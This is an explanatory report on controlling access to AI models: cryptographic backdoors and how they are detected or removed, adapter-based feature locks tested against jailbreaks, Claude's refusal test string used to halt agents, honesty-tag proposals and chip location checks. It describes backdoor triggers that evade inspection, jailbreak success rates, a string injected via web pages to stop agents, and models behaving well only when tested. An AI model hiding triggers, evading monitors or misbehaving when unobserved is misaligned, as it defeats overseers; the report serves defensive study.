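In the version for language models, the company hides the seed in the prompt's wording using steganography, which conceals one message inside another. This version has no signature, so a single observed trigger reveals the seed.

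Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues judge this type of obfuscation to be far from practical. The backdoor is also hidden only among other obfuscated networks, so if one company released an obfuscated network while its competitors released ordinary ones, customers would have good reason to ask why.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues took a more practical approach by building cryptographic checks from the components of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An inspector with the weights may notice something unusual, but she cannot find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, so testing will not show her what that behaviour is. Scanners that look for memorised triggers would probably fail too, because the model does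 not learn the check from examples.

The next table compares the constructions that come with proofs.

| Construction | Hidden from someone with the weights | One observed trigger reveals the key | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No | No | Any classifier |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Networks with one random hidden layer |
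| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Yes, except for a small advantage | Yes | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer |
| Obfuscated check with signature (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Yes | No | Networks that the company obfuscates |

A developer who openly announces an access mechanism does not need to hide it, and can use the plain signature check to protect against forgery without the overhead of obfuscation.

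### A signed request with a date

Suppose the developer of the chemistry model replaces the six-word phrase with a signature check and then publishes the weights. A tester writes a question, adds the date and signs both together:

$$
\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}(sk,\ \text{question}\,\|\,\text{date})
$$

The symbol ‖ joins the two texts, and sk is the tester's private key. The model gives a full answer only if σ is a valid signature for that question and date.

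As with any digital signature, a person who takes the model apart finds only the public key and cannot sign with it. The private key was never in the training data either, so an employee who leaks that data does not reveal the key. An attacker would instead target the tester's computer, where the private key is stored.

The six-word phrase would have worked with any question, but someone who records the tester's message cannot reuse its signature with another question. The check also fails if he changes the date or a single letter.

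But if he sends the whole message again unchanged, the check accepts it, because the model calculates its output from its weights and its input, and both are the same as before. It has no memory of earlier conversations, so it can't tell whether the signature has already been used. It also has no clock, so it can't check the date on its own. The software around the model can put today's date into the system prompt for comparison, but someone replaying the message on a downloaded copy also controls the system prompt and can write in the old date.

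A counter that accepts each request number only once has the same problem, because the count has to be stored outside the model, where the owner of the machine can reset it. Even without tampering, each copy of the model has its own counter, so a recorded message works once on every copy.

Another standard remedy is a challenge, in which the system picks a new random number and the key holder signs it along with the request. This works well on a server that the developer controls. But the owner of a downloaded copy can paste an old number and its signature into a new conversation, and the model cannot detect that they are being reused.

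The danger of replay depends on the message. Someone who replays the chemistry question gets only the answer to that question, which he may already have recorded. A signed shutdown command is much more dangerous, because anyone who recorded it could use it against every copy of the model, on any day. The developer could include a machine's serial number in the signed message, but the model would again need trustworthy software to tell it which machine it is running on.

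The signature also has to cover all of the input it authorizes. Ngo and colleagues turned their signature check into a login for an image classifier. Without a valid key, its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.09%, no better than chance. But to save time, the system signs only a small corner of the first picture in each batch. A copied signature would therefore be valid for any batch whose first picture has the same corner, and plain white corners are common. Users also give the system their private keys so that it can sign for them. This makes a key no safer than a password, since anyone who breaks into the system can copy it.

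### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An operator who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn trigger x* and chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

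The game only works if the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, he could make the two cases impossible for the defender to tell apart.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is

$$
\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)
$$

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender errs in roughly one case in a thousand.

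The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a small random set of inputs and learns a new function from them. The set is so small that it probably contains none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the output. The defender then compares the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input, repeats the procedure many times, and takes a majority vote.

That strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Decision trees have an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and only about one random input in a million reaches a given answer that is 20 questions deep. A trigger that affects very few inputs must involve such a deep answer, so the defender runs the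 tree once and flags the input if its path is unusually long.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for logic circuits in general, because an attacker can build an obfuscated circuit whose trigger no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing at random. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient monitor can be guaranteed to catch every trigger in every network. But the proof assumes an attacker who deliberately obfuscates the whole function, and triggers that come from ordinary training may be much easier to catch.

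A plain signature check is easy to monitor. A customer who finds the public key in the weights can run the same check on every incoming message. The customer can't create a trigger, but can recognise each one and log or block it before it reaches the model. A developer who intends to send commands to other people's copies has to expect that those commands may be logged or blocked.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

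None of the proofs that a backdoor can be hidden guarantees that it is hard to remove. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs without anyone having to detect them and does no harm if there are none.

They explain the principle with a program P that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of its inputs. Arithmetic is modulo some number, so that results wrap around as on a clock. Instead of asking for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and calculates

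$$
x+y=(x+u)+(y-u)
$$

using P for each of the three operations. Each one is now a random-looking problem, so all three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, whatever x and y are. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result. An attacker who had corrupted one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, such as a price that rises steadily with floor area. To evaluate a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary input. The defender queries the model at both points and extrapolates linearly from its answers to estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate,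 without using the model's own answer to the suspicious input. The number of queries does not depend on how many features the input has, so this can take much less computation than training a new model.

The method magnifies the model's ordinary errors. In the basic version, the guarantee for an input with ten features allows an error 200 times the model's usual one. The researchers reduced this magnification for cases when the noise in the real data is not malicious. They also proved results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can recover an entire clean model.

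These guarantees require that the true answers follow a known, simple rule and that the model be accurate on average. They assume nothing else about what the attacker did to the model, so they guarantee the removal of even cryptographically undetectable backdoors. The theorems do not extend to language models, because nobody knows a formula for, say, computing the answer to a chemistry question from a model's answers to random other questions.

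A cruder method is to disturb the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. It works if the noise is larger than the changes that activate the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, or encode the signature with enough redundancy to survive the noise. For text, a service could reword every message before the model reads it, which would spoil an ordinary signature even if nobody knew it was there.

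### Cutting out the check

Someone who has the weights and can see a signature check can also delete it. In the 2022 design, the check runs beside the original model, and a final switch chooses between the two outputs. Removing the check and setting the switch to always choose the original model's output leaves that model intact.

Ngo and colleagues state that their ownership mark survives any change to the classifier. Their proof assumes that the thief changes only the classifier, not the part that checks signatures. But the thief they describe obtained the model through malware or an insider, and so would have the whole file. They acknowledge that their schemes work only when others have black-box access.

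Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a network can resist further training. They put three copies of the network side by side and output the majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same. Because no such change improves the output, training leaves the weights as they are. The proof covers networks whose units output only 0 or 1. A customer would soon notice that the model could not be fine-tuned, and could delete two of the copies and train the third.

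A hidden backdoor is harder to remove because nobody knows where it is, but it can still be fragile. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues depends on sums that come to almost exactly zero, so a little random noise in the first layer would probably destroy most of the key holder's advantage while barely affecting the model's ordinary performance. The same paper mentions a separate 2026 design for image classifiers that survived several defences in experiments, which is useful evidence of robustness but not a proof.

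Obfuscation might prevent this kind of editing, since the customer can't tell which parts of the network do what. But he can still distil the network into a new model. Black-box undetectability guarantees that the old model answers as a clean model would on every input he can find. The new model therefore learns what it would have learned from a clean teacher, and doesn't learn the backdoor. Distillation takes far more work than deleting a visible check, and the new model may be somewhat less capable.

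If a model is locked so that it answers chemistry questions only when given a valid signature, a new model trained on its refusals learns nothing about chemistry. But the locked model's weights still contain the knowledge, so a thief who has them doesn't need a signature. He can delete the signature check if he finds it, or fine-tune the model on a few good answers, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models. The check protects the chemistry answers only while it runs on a machine that he cannot alter.

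## Gates and fixed strings outside the model's weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can control access without training a secret into the weights. Ordinary software looks up the user's account in a list of permissions to determine what the model may do for that person. A near match doesn't grant access, and fine-tuning the model doesn't affect the check.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company has since 9 November 2026 offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, through schemes such as its Cyber Verification Program. Mythos has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, the version for other customers, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A researcher at a verified organisation gets access through her organisation's account rather than a secret phrase, and Anthropic can end that access by changing the account.

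### Locket

A gate that chooses between whole models becomes impractical when a company wants to lock many abilities separately. Locking eight features in any combination would require 255 locked models. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) described a more practical design for chatbot companies that want to sell features such as mathematics or database programming individually.

Locket uses adapters, which are small sets of weights that software can attach to a model and detach again without changing the original weights. Each adapter makes the model refuse one feature. When a customer logs in, the server checks which features she has paid for and attaches the adapters for the rest. This takes about a second per session, and each adapter adds less than 2% to the number of weights. The customer has no feature-unlocking password to pass on, but she can still share her login.

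The researchers trained each adapter to respond to questions about its feature with an apology. They used latent adversarial training to make the refusals harder to get around. At each step, a search finds the small change in the model's internal activity that would make it most likely to answer, and the adapter then learns to refuse despite that change. The training also keeps the model's answers to general questions close to the original ones.

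Attaching several adapters at once caused a new problem. Each adapter pushes the model towards refusal, and with ordinary ways of combining them the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". Locket therefore limits the strength of the combined adapters in each layer:

$$
\Delta W=\sum_{i\in L}\Delta W_i
\qquad
\Delta W_{\text{used}}=\Delta W\cdot\min\left(1,\;\frac{\tau\,\max_i\|\Delta W_i\|}{\|\Delta W\|}\right)
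$$

ΔW_i is the change that adapter i makes to the layer's weights, and L is the set of adapters for features the customer may not use. The double bars denote the most that a set of weights can amplify its input, and τ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the strongest single adapter measures 2, the combination measures 5, and τ is 0.8, the limit is 1.6, so the server multiplies the combined change by 1.6/5, or 0.32.

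He et al. compared Locket with password locks they had trained themselves. Their attacks ranged from filling the prompt with examples of answered questions to using software to search for a prompt that would unlock the model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that got past a lock on mathematics.

| Attack | DeepSeek 7B Math, password | DeepSeek 7B Math, Locket | Llama 3 8B, password | Llama 3 8B, Locket |
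|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 57 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GCG | 87 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| TAP | 91 | 2 | 90 | 3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 95 | 5 | 93 | 5 |

Across all the features and models tested, the attacks succeeded in 12% to 97% of attempts against password locks and in at most 5% against Locket. Much of this difference probably comes from adversarial training, which the password locks did not get. The account check leaves no password to steal, but it can't stop a clever prompt, because the model still does the refusing. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no words such as "sorry", whether or not the answer was correct.

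The adapters had a clearer advantage when the researchers locked several features at once. When they password-locked both mathematics and database programming, the DeepSeek model still solved 35% of the mathematics problems it was supposed to refuse, compared with 40% before any locking. When they used Locket's adapters instead, it solved none of those problems.

Locking some features may make the model worse at those a customer has paid for. He and colleagues report that the largest loss on an unlocked feature was 7 percentage points. When they locked database programming and general knowledge in Llama 3, its mathematics score fell from 28% to 21%, so a customer who had paid for mathematics would lose a quarter of the correct answers. They attribute this to overlap between the features, since their general-knowledge test includes mathematics questions.

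### A key in a fixed position

In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (October 2026), Shaaban and Elmahallawy kept the secret key but changed how the system reads it. Their design, also named LOCKET, protects personal details in an organisation's private documents. The organisation trains one adapter on the original documents and another on a copy with the personal details masked. A request that begins with the right key goes to the first adapter, and every other request goes to the second.

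The key is 20 random letters and digits, or about 119 bits of entropy. The organisation's private tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) turns the whole key into one special token that the public tokenizer doesn't contain. A small network reads the model's internal activity at the first token and chooses the adapter. The software then removes the key, and the model answers.

The position matters because a language model computes its activity at each token from only that token and the ones before it. Nothing later in the prompt can change the activity at the first token, so a jailbreak or a stolen key in the middle of a document doesn't affect the choice. The network chose correctly on all 3,922 new test prompts, which included jailbreaks and genuine keys in the wrong place. The researchers also tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in first position, and only the key opened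 the lock. Nobody could test a six-word phrase this thoroughly, because there are far too many combinations.

Choosing the right adapter does not guarantee that it is safe. In one test, the attacker had 50 candidate names for a gap in a court document and checked which one the model ranked as most likely. Qwen3 8B picked the right name 53% of the time with the key and 7.5% of the time without it, which is still well above the 2% expected from guessing. In another test on a smaller model, 15,000 generated texts contained 46 real personal details with the key and no more than three without it.

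The organisation can replace a stolen key by creating a new token and retraining the small network, without changing the adapters. But everyone in a department may share one key, so its use doesn't identify a person. An ordinary login could choose the adapter directly, as in the design by He and colleagues, and would also record who asked. Shaaban and Elmahallawy suggest adding such permission checks in front of their system, and treat misuse by authorised insiders as out of scope.

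### What a thief or downloader gets

Both designs assume that the attacker has only black-box access. Someone who steals Locket's weights can use every feature by running the original model without the adapters, and doesn't need the fine-tuning that opens a password lock. A server fault that kept the adapters from attaching could also give a customer every feature.

The key-gated design has a safer default, since the gate selects the masked adapter if the key is missing or damaged. But a thief who copies both adapters can ignore the gate and attach the revealing one. Because fine-tuning puts the private details only into the revealing adapter, the organisation could keep that adapter on its own servers and publish the original model and the masked adapter without exposing those details to downloaders.

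The developer of the chemistry model could do the same only if the original weights lacked the dangerous knowledge. If the model learned its chemistry during its initial training, an adapter can suppress the answers, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the adapter.

### Claude's refusal test string

Server software can also respond to a fixed string, and in early 2026 the general public could use one such string to stop Claude.

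Since Claude 4, separate programs called classifiers have been able to cut off an answer that seems to break Anthropic's rules. The customer's software then receives a refusal code, which originally came with no explanation, and must remove the refused part of the conversation or the refusals continue. Anthropic documented a test string that always triggered such a refusal, so developers could check how their software handled one without writing a forbidden request.

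The string also worked when it appeared in text Claude was reading. Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, warned in January 2026 that a single string read as data could cause trouble, and expected people to put it in malware to prevent analysis. The string's first popular use was on the site of Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models. He added it to every page, and Claude then ended conversations in which users asked about those pages. By 13 February, cerement (2026) had reproduced the string on a personal web page, in *of agents and refusals*, and remarked that it had made the rounds a couple of days before.

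Programmers used the string to keep Claude away from their code. *A project to reject AI agents via AGENTS.md* offers ready-made files with notices that AI agents are unwelcome, including a file meant for Claude. A plugin for the wiki software DokuWiki includes the string in a no-agents.md notice, with instructions to count the R's in the string and then sleep for that many centuries.

The best-documented case comes from Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that in early March 2026 volunteers noticed a new account writing articles with AI. The account belonged to an agent built on Claude, which admitted this when asked. An editor used the string against the agent, and it stopped responding. About a week later it returned to answer a question on its talk page, where users leave messages for each other. Another editor tried the string again, but the agent carried on and complained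 of harassment. That editor searched the agent's public code and found that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

*The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, is written in the agent's own name and describes the first attempt from the agent's side. Every time a scheduled program fetched the talk page, the session ended without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then made the software replace the string before Claude could read it, and cleared the stored conversation, which still contained the string.

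The string could also help someone avoid inspection. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of a company that submits a design document for an automated audit. If the document contained the string in a footer or a comment, the audit could end before running any checks, and might appear in the record to have finished normally. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* adds that customers could stop a compliance program from reviewing their conversations, and lists a case of malware that used the technique.

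Frichette notes that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed its system so that the string no longer had this effect. A later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes refusals that include a category and an explanation, which should make an unexpected refusal much quicker to trace.

### Trusted channels and untrusted text

When a customer's software sends a request to a model on a server, it fills in the account key, the name of the model and various settings. Only someone who controls that software can write in the settings, so they are a trusted channel. The software also sends the messages, which are untrusted text because they may include a web page, an email or a comment that a stranger wrote.

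The test string was a command from the developer, but Anthropic's servers accepted it in the messages. The servers checked that the request came from a real customer, but not that the customer had written the string. A Wikipedia editor with no Anthropic account could therefore stop someone else's session.

Publishing the string was a smaller mistake, if it was one at all. Developers needed to know the test string to use it, and a secret one would have become public as soon as somebody found it on a web page and copied it. Anthropic could have put the test command in the settings, where no web page could reach it. That would have been easier than adding a digital signature to show who had issued the command. One of Aphyr's readers predicted a fix of this kind, which would still allow the tripwire in the request but not in the input.

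The agent's account compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag on purpose so that people can test them. The comparison fits the refusal string's intended use. It fails when strangers put the string where someone else's agent would read it, because people normally put the EICAR file on their own computers.

Some of these strangers had reasonable aims, but the string was unreliable for them too. It stopped the Wikipedia agent only until the operator added a filter, which any operator could do. It therefore worked against people who hadn't heard of it, but not against anyone determined to keep an agent running. An overseer's shutdown command, by contrast, should be hard for outsiders to issue and hard for operators to block.

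Ordinary text can also cause a refusal, so retiring the string did not solve the wider problem. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes malware that carried text on forbidden subjects, which made some AI scanners refuse before reporting on the code. Conventional detection methods still work against it, according to the account quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). A developer can't fix this by moving the trigger into the settings, because a safety filter is useful only if it reacts to the content of messages. Cohen recommends that anyone using a model as a scanner treat a refusal as a missing result and send the file to another kind of check.

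Server software can sometimes authenticate text after a customer has handled it. Anthropic sends developers Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back as the conversation continues. The company's servers now check that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and return an error if it does not, so a customer cannot move a block into a different conversation. The refusal string was not similarly tied to a sender or a conversation.

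### A string that promises honesty

Lukas Finnveden's essay *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, August 2025) proposes a fixed string for a different purpose, to help a developer convince a model that the developer is telling the truth. The essay considers a future model whose goals differ from its developer's. The developer might want to offer the model something it values, such as computing time, in return for evidence about those goals.

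The model would have good reason to doubt the offer. Developers control almost everything a model sees, and they often test models in invented situations. The "Sleeper Agents" paper included an experiment that resembled such an offer, and the researchers did not follow through when the model confessed. Finnveden advises against repeating that kind of experiment unless the researchers keep their promises.

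Under his proposal, a company chooses an "honesty string" and commits never to deceive a model in a conversation where the company has presented the string. Researchers can still invent situations for their tests, as long as they leave the string out. The company also promises not to mislead its models about which string is the real one.

The commitment doesn't cover pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Finnveden wants companies to announce the string publicly so that later models will read about it in that text. Some public discussions of the string will contain false statements next to it, and a company could not promise otherwise without censoring the discussions. He hopes a capable model would recognise the discussions as genuine because they would be hard to fake on such a scale.

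### Forethought's draft policy

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (6 May 2026) turns the idea into rules that a company could adopt. It is a rough research note, based on only a few days' thought about the policy. The policy replaces the single string with a pair of tags, and the company promises not to deceive a model with any statement between them. That promise is easier to keep than one covering a whole conversation, which might also contain a customer's mistakes.

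The draft requires the company to try to include material about the policy in pre-training, along with internal records of how staff have used the tags, where this is practical. The company must not remove evidence of violations from the training data. After pre-training, the model learns to recognise the exact tags and to distinguish them from similar strings with different spacing or capitalisation.

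The company should also use the tags rarely, when a model might otherwise disbelieve something important. If it put "this is a real task and not a test" between tags at the start of every real task, a model could infer that any task without the tags was a test, and could hide bad behaviour by behaving well only on those tasks. Forethought therefore wants models to learn that missing tags are no significant evidence of deception.

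Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter. Employees who exposed violations would be protected from retaliation. The draft leaves open whether to publish the tags themselves, because publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real but would also make it easier for other people to try them.

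### Who else could use the tags

Anyone who knows an honesty tag can type it, just as anyone could paste Claude's refusal string. Victims of a false refusal had a session stopped and spent some hours searching for the cause, whereas a false honesty tag could lead a model to accept an offer that nobody intends to honor. The company would also lose credibility, since later models might read about the deception and trust the tags less.

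Finnveden and Forethought both rely mainly on a filter that would remove the tags from everything outside users send and, by default, from the company's employees' tools, letting them through only for authorised messages. The Wikipedia case offers some support for this, because the second attempt failed once the operator's software replaced the string. But that filter had to recognise only one exact string. A model that has learned to trust a tag might also trust a near copy, as the IdentityLock experiments showed with wake words. Forethought would make the filter catch similar strings too, and have the company report any evidence of such confusion when it releases a model.

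A better option in the draft is to give the tag its own token, like the private key token in Shaaban and Elmahallawy's design. The tokenizer can split a typed tag into ordinary tokens, which the model need not treat as authorized. If only software behind an administrator's login can insert the special token, the tag becomes a trusted channel, and keeping its text secret no longer matters much.

A user could make up a string and tell the model that it is the real honesty string, and no one could have filtered for it in advance. Finnveden suggests training models to trust only the string they have learned. He concedes that customers who can fine-tune a model could probably train this caution away, so the company would have to monitor their fine-tuning or stop offering it.

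He also considered a cryptographic check, in which the model knows a public key and believes only people who prove that they hold the private key. He knew of no scheme that a language model could check in its own processing, so it would need an outside tool, and he guessed that protecting the tool would be about as hard as filtering the string. Goldwasser and colleagues built signature checks into a shallow network, which suggests that engineers could build the check into the model, although someone could still replay a recorded message.

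A larger problem is that even a perfect signature shows only who sent a statement, and the model already suspects that the sender may be lying. The company holds the private key, controls what the model reads and, as Forethought points out, could fake the output of any tool the model used for checking. The model's reasons to believe a tagged statement have to come from the company's public commitments, its record of keeping them, and the chance that an employee would expose a lie. If the model can't tell whether its information about these is genuine, the tag is of little use to it.

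Employees could also misuse the tags without the company's approval. Finnveden accepts that some of them have enough access to bypass the filter, but argues that it is still worth making this harder and limiting it to fewer people. Forethought's log would cover authorised uses and any unauthorised ones that the company knows about. If an employee bypassed both the filter and the log, the compliance officer would have no record of that use to review.

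Both proposals make an exception for safety testing. Some models must withstand every kind of input, including lies between honesty tags, and testers can only check this by telling such lies. The company would first train these models to know that, for them, text between the tags may be false. Finnveden says the company must choose, for each model, between testing it on everything and being able to communicate credibly with it. He expects few models to need both.

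The filter and the special token work only where the company controls the server. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model also controls its tokenizer and can insert the token before any statement. Forethought proposes that the company train models to understand when enforcement is weak. For an open-weight model, that means training it to give the tags no special trust.

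## Tracking and disabling functions in AI chips

The developer's software controls no longer apply once a model is downloaded, but the model still needs chips to run. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the leading maker is the American company Nvidia. US export rules bar its most advanced chips from China, but smugglers take them there anyway. Members of Congress therefore want chips that can be located after the sale, and one of them also wants chips that will not start without permission.

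A chip with a location check works normally but lets someone find out roughly where it is. A licensed chip runs only while it has a current permission, whereas a chip with remote shutdown runs until someone sends it a command to stop. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* counts locating a chip as oversight and limiting what it can do as enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder form of enforcement than a shutdown, a cap on how many chips an owner can link together, which would leave each chip working but make it harder to train a large model.

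### Identity keys and attestation

All of these functions require a way to tell chips apart. The manufacturer puts a different private key into each chip, where the owner is not supposed to be able to read it, and vouches for the matching public key. The chip can then sign messages that no other chip could have signed. An attestation is a signed statement of what the chip is running. A trusted server checks the signature and compares the statement with its expected contents.

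Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's machine collects measurements from the GPU of its configuration, including its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The GPU signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then compares them with reference values that the company recorded when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

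The chemistry model could not distinguish a new signed message from a recorded one because it had no clock or memory of its own. A chip can do so if its designers include a random-number generator and a counter that only goes up. The owner could still try to open the chip and alter these parts, but that is much harder than editing a downloaded model's file.

### Timing the reply

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. People can fake the signals, which often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Most proposals measure delay instead. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, explains how this works in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip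 answers with proof of its identity. The message has to contain a new random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the answer took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the answer takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

$$
d_{\max}=\tfrac12\times 200\ \tfrac{\text{km}}{\text{ms}}\times t \;=\; 100\ \tfrac{\text{km}}{\text{ms}}\times t
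$$

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip after 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,000 km. It therefore can't be in Hainan or mainland China, because the nearest large part of China, Hainan's southern tip, is about 1,900 km away. Radio links carry signals at nearly the speed of light, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km, still short of Hainan. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because real cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

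Extra delay can only make a chip look further away. If a busy network raises the response time to 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes much of southern China. A slow response doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest response, since one fast response is enough to clear the owner. A smuggler can't make a chip look closer by slowing its responses, but could blame the network for the delay.

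A relay doesn't help him either. He could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to pass the landmark's number to a chip in Shenzhen and send the signature back, but Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so the round trip by fibre adds at least 25 ms to the response time.

A stolen identity key defeats the check. The computer in Kuala Lumpur could use the key to sign the number and answer in a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The response time would then indicate the location of the key rather than the chip. Each extracted key hides only one chip, so the scheme can tolerate a few thefts, but it would fail if someone found a cheap way to extract the key from any chip of a given model.

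Faking the software around the key may be easier than extracting the key. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports location checks but concedes that software and firmware versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that these versions would still deter large smuggling projects, because equipping a data centre would mean faking the location of many thousands of chips.

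The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip. The landmark can then detect that the chip is missing, but not where it went. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore suggests combining the timing check with a central register of chips. Even so, an alarm may come too late. Grunewald describes shell companies that import chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them on to China and disappear. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the timing check also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It proposes using the check to decide which sites need inspection by video or in person, and warns that an owner could fake the video with AI.

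Cost is a weak objection. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at about $25,000 each per year. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the lower estimate may be realistic. Both estimates are small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to a Financial Times investigation, reached China in three months.

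### Licences and remote shutdown

A licence for a chip can be a signed message that contains the chip's identity and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature with a built-in public key, and does not run if the licence is missing or out of date. The issuer can stop a chip without sending it anything, by not renewing its licence.

With remote shutdown, the chip runs by default and stops when it receives a valid signed command. An owner can prevent this by blocking the command or unplugging the network cable. A smuggler would expect a shutdown command and block it, while a hospital that had bought its chips legally probably would not, so the function is less reliable against its intended targets than against legal owners.

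| | Location check | Expiring licence | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip goes offline | It keeps working, but nobody can locate it | It stops when the licence runs out | It keeps working |
| An attacker steals the operator's signing key | He can issue false location reports | He can license smuggled chips | He can stop every chip he can reach |
| The operator's server fails | Checks stop | Honest owners' chips stop as their licences run out | Commands stop |

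If licences last a month, a smuggled chip may work for a month after the theft, but honest owners can also keep using their chips for up to a month if the issuer fails. One-day licences would disable smuggled chips sooner, but a weekend outage at the issuer could shut down chips worldwide.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and keeping unlicensed ones from starting. A copy of the story on the industry forum SemiWiki adds that the licensing part would be technically harder.

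The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Foster co-sponsored in the House, focused on detecting smuggling. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would have to equip advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the term broadly to include on-site audits, certificates from American companies that run the chips themselves, and timing checks through a landmark server. The government could therefore satisfy that version without any new function in the chip.

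China objected soon afterwards. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips have "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator also mentioned the American calls for tracking. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the experts were unnamed and that Nvidia denied its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them.

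Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, rejects built-in controls that could disable a GPU without its user's consent, and cites the Clipper chip as a warning. But the company accepted monitoring software that customers control.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced such software, which became Fleet Intelligence, and described it as optional and unable to change anything on the GPU. TRT World reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, which is the landmark method. The service is still less complete than a national tracking system would need to be. Nvidia offers attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the service doesn't attest the older H100s that vendors in Shenzhen have sold openly. The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones" such as countries, but Nvidia's *Fleet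 Intelligence User Guide* shows that customers assign machines to zones themselves, so a zone label isn't evidence of where a chip is.

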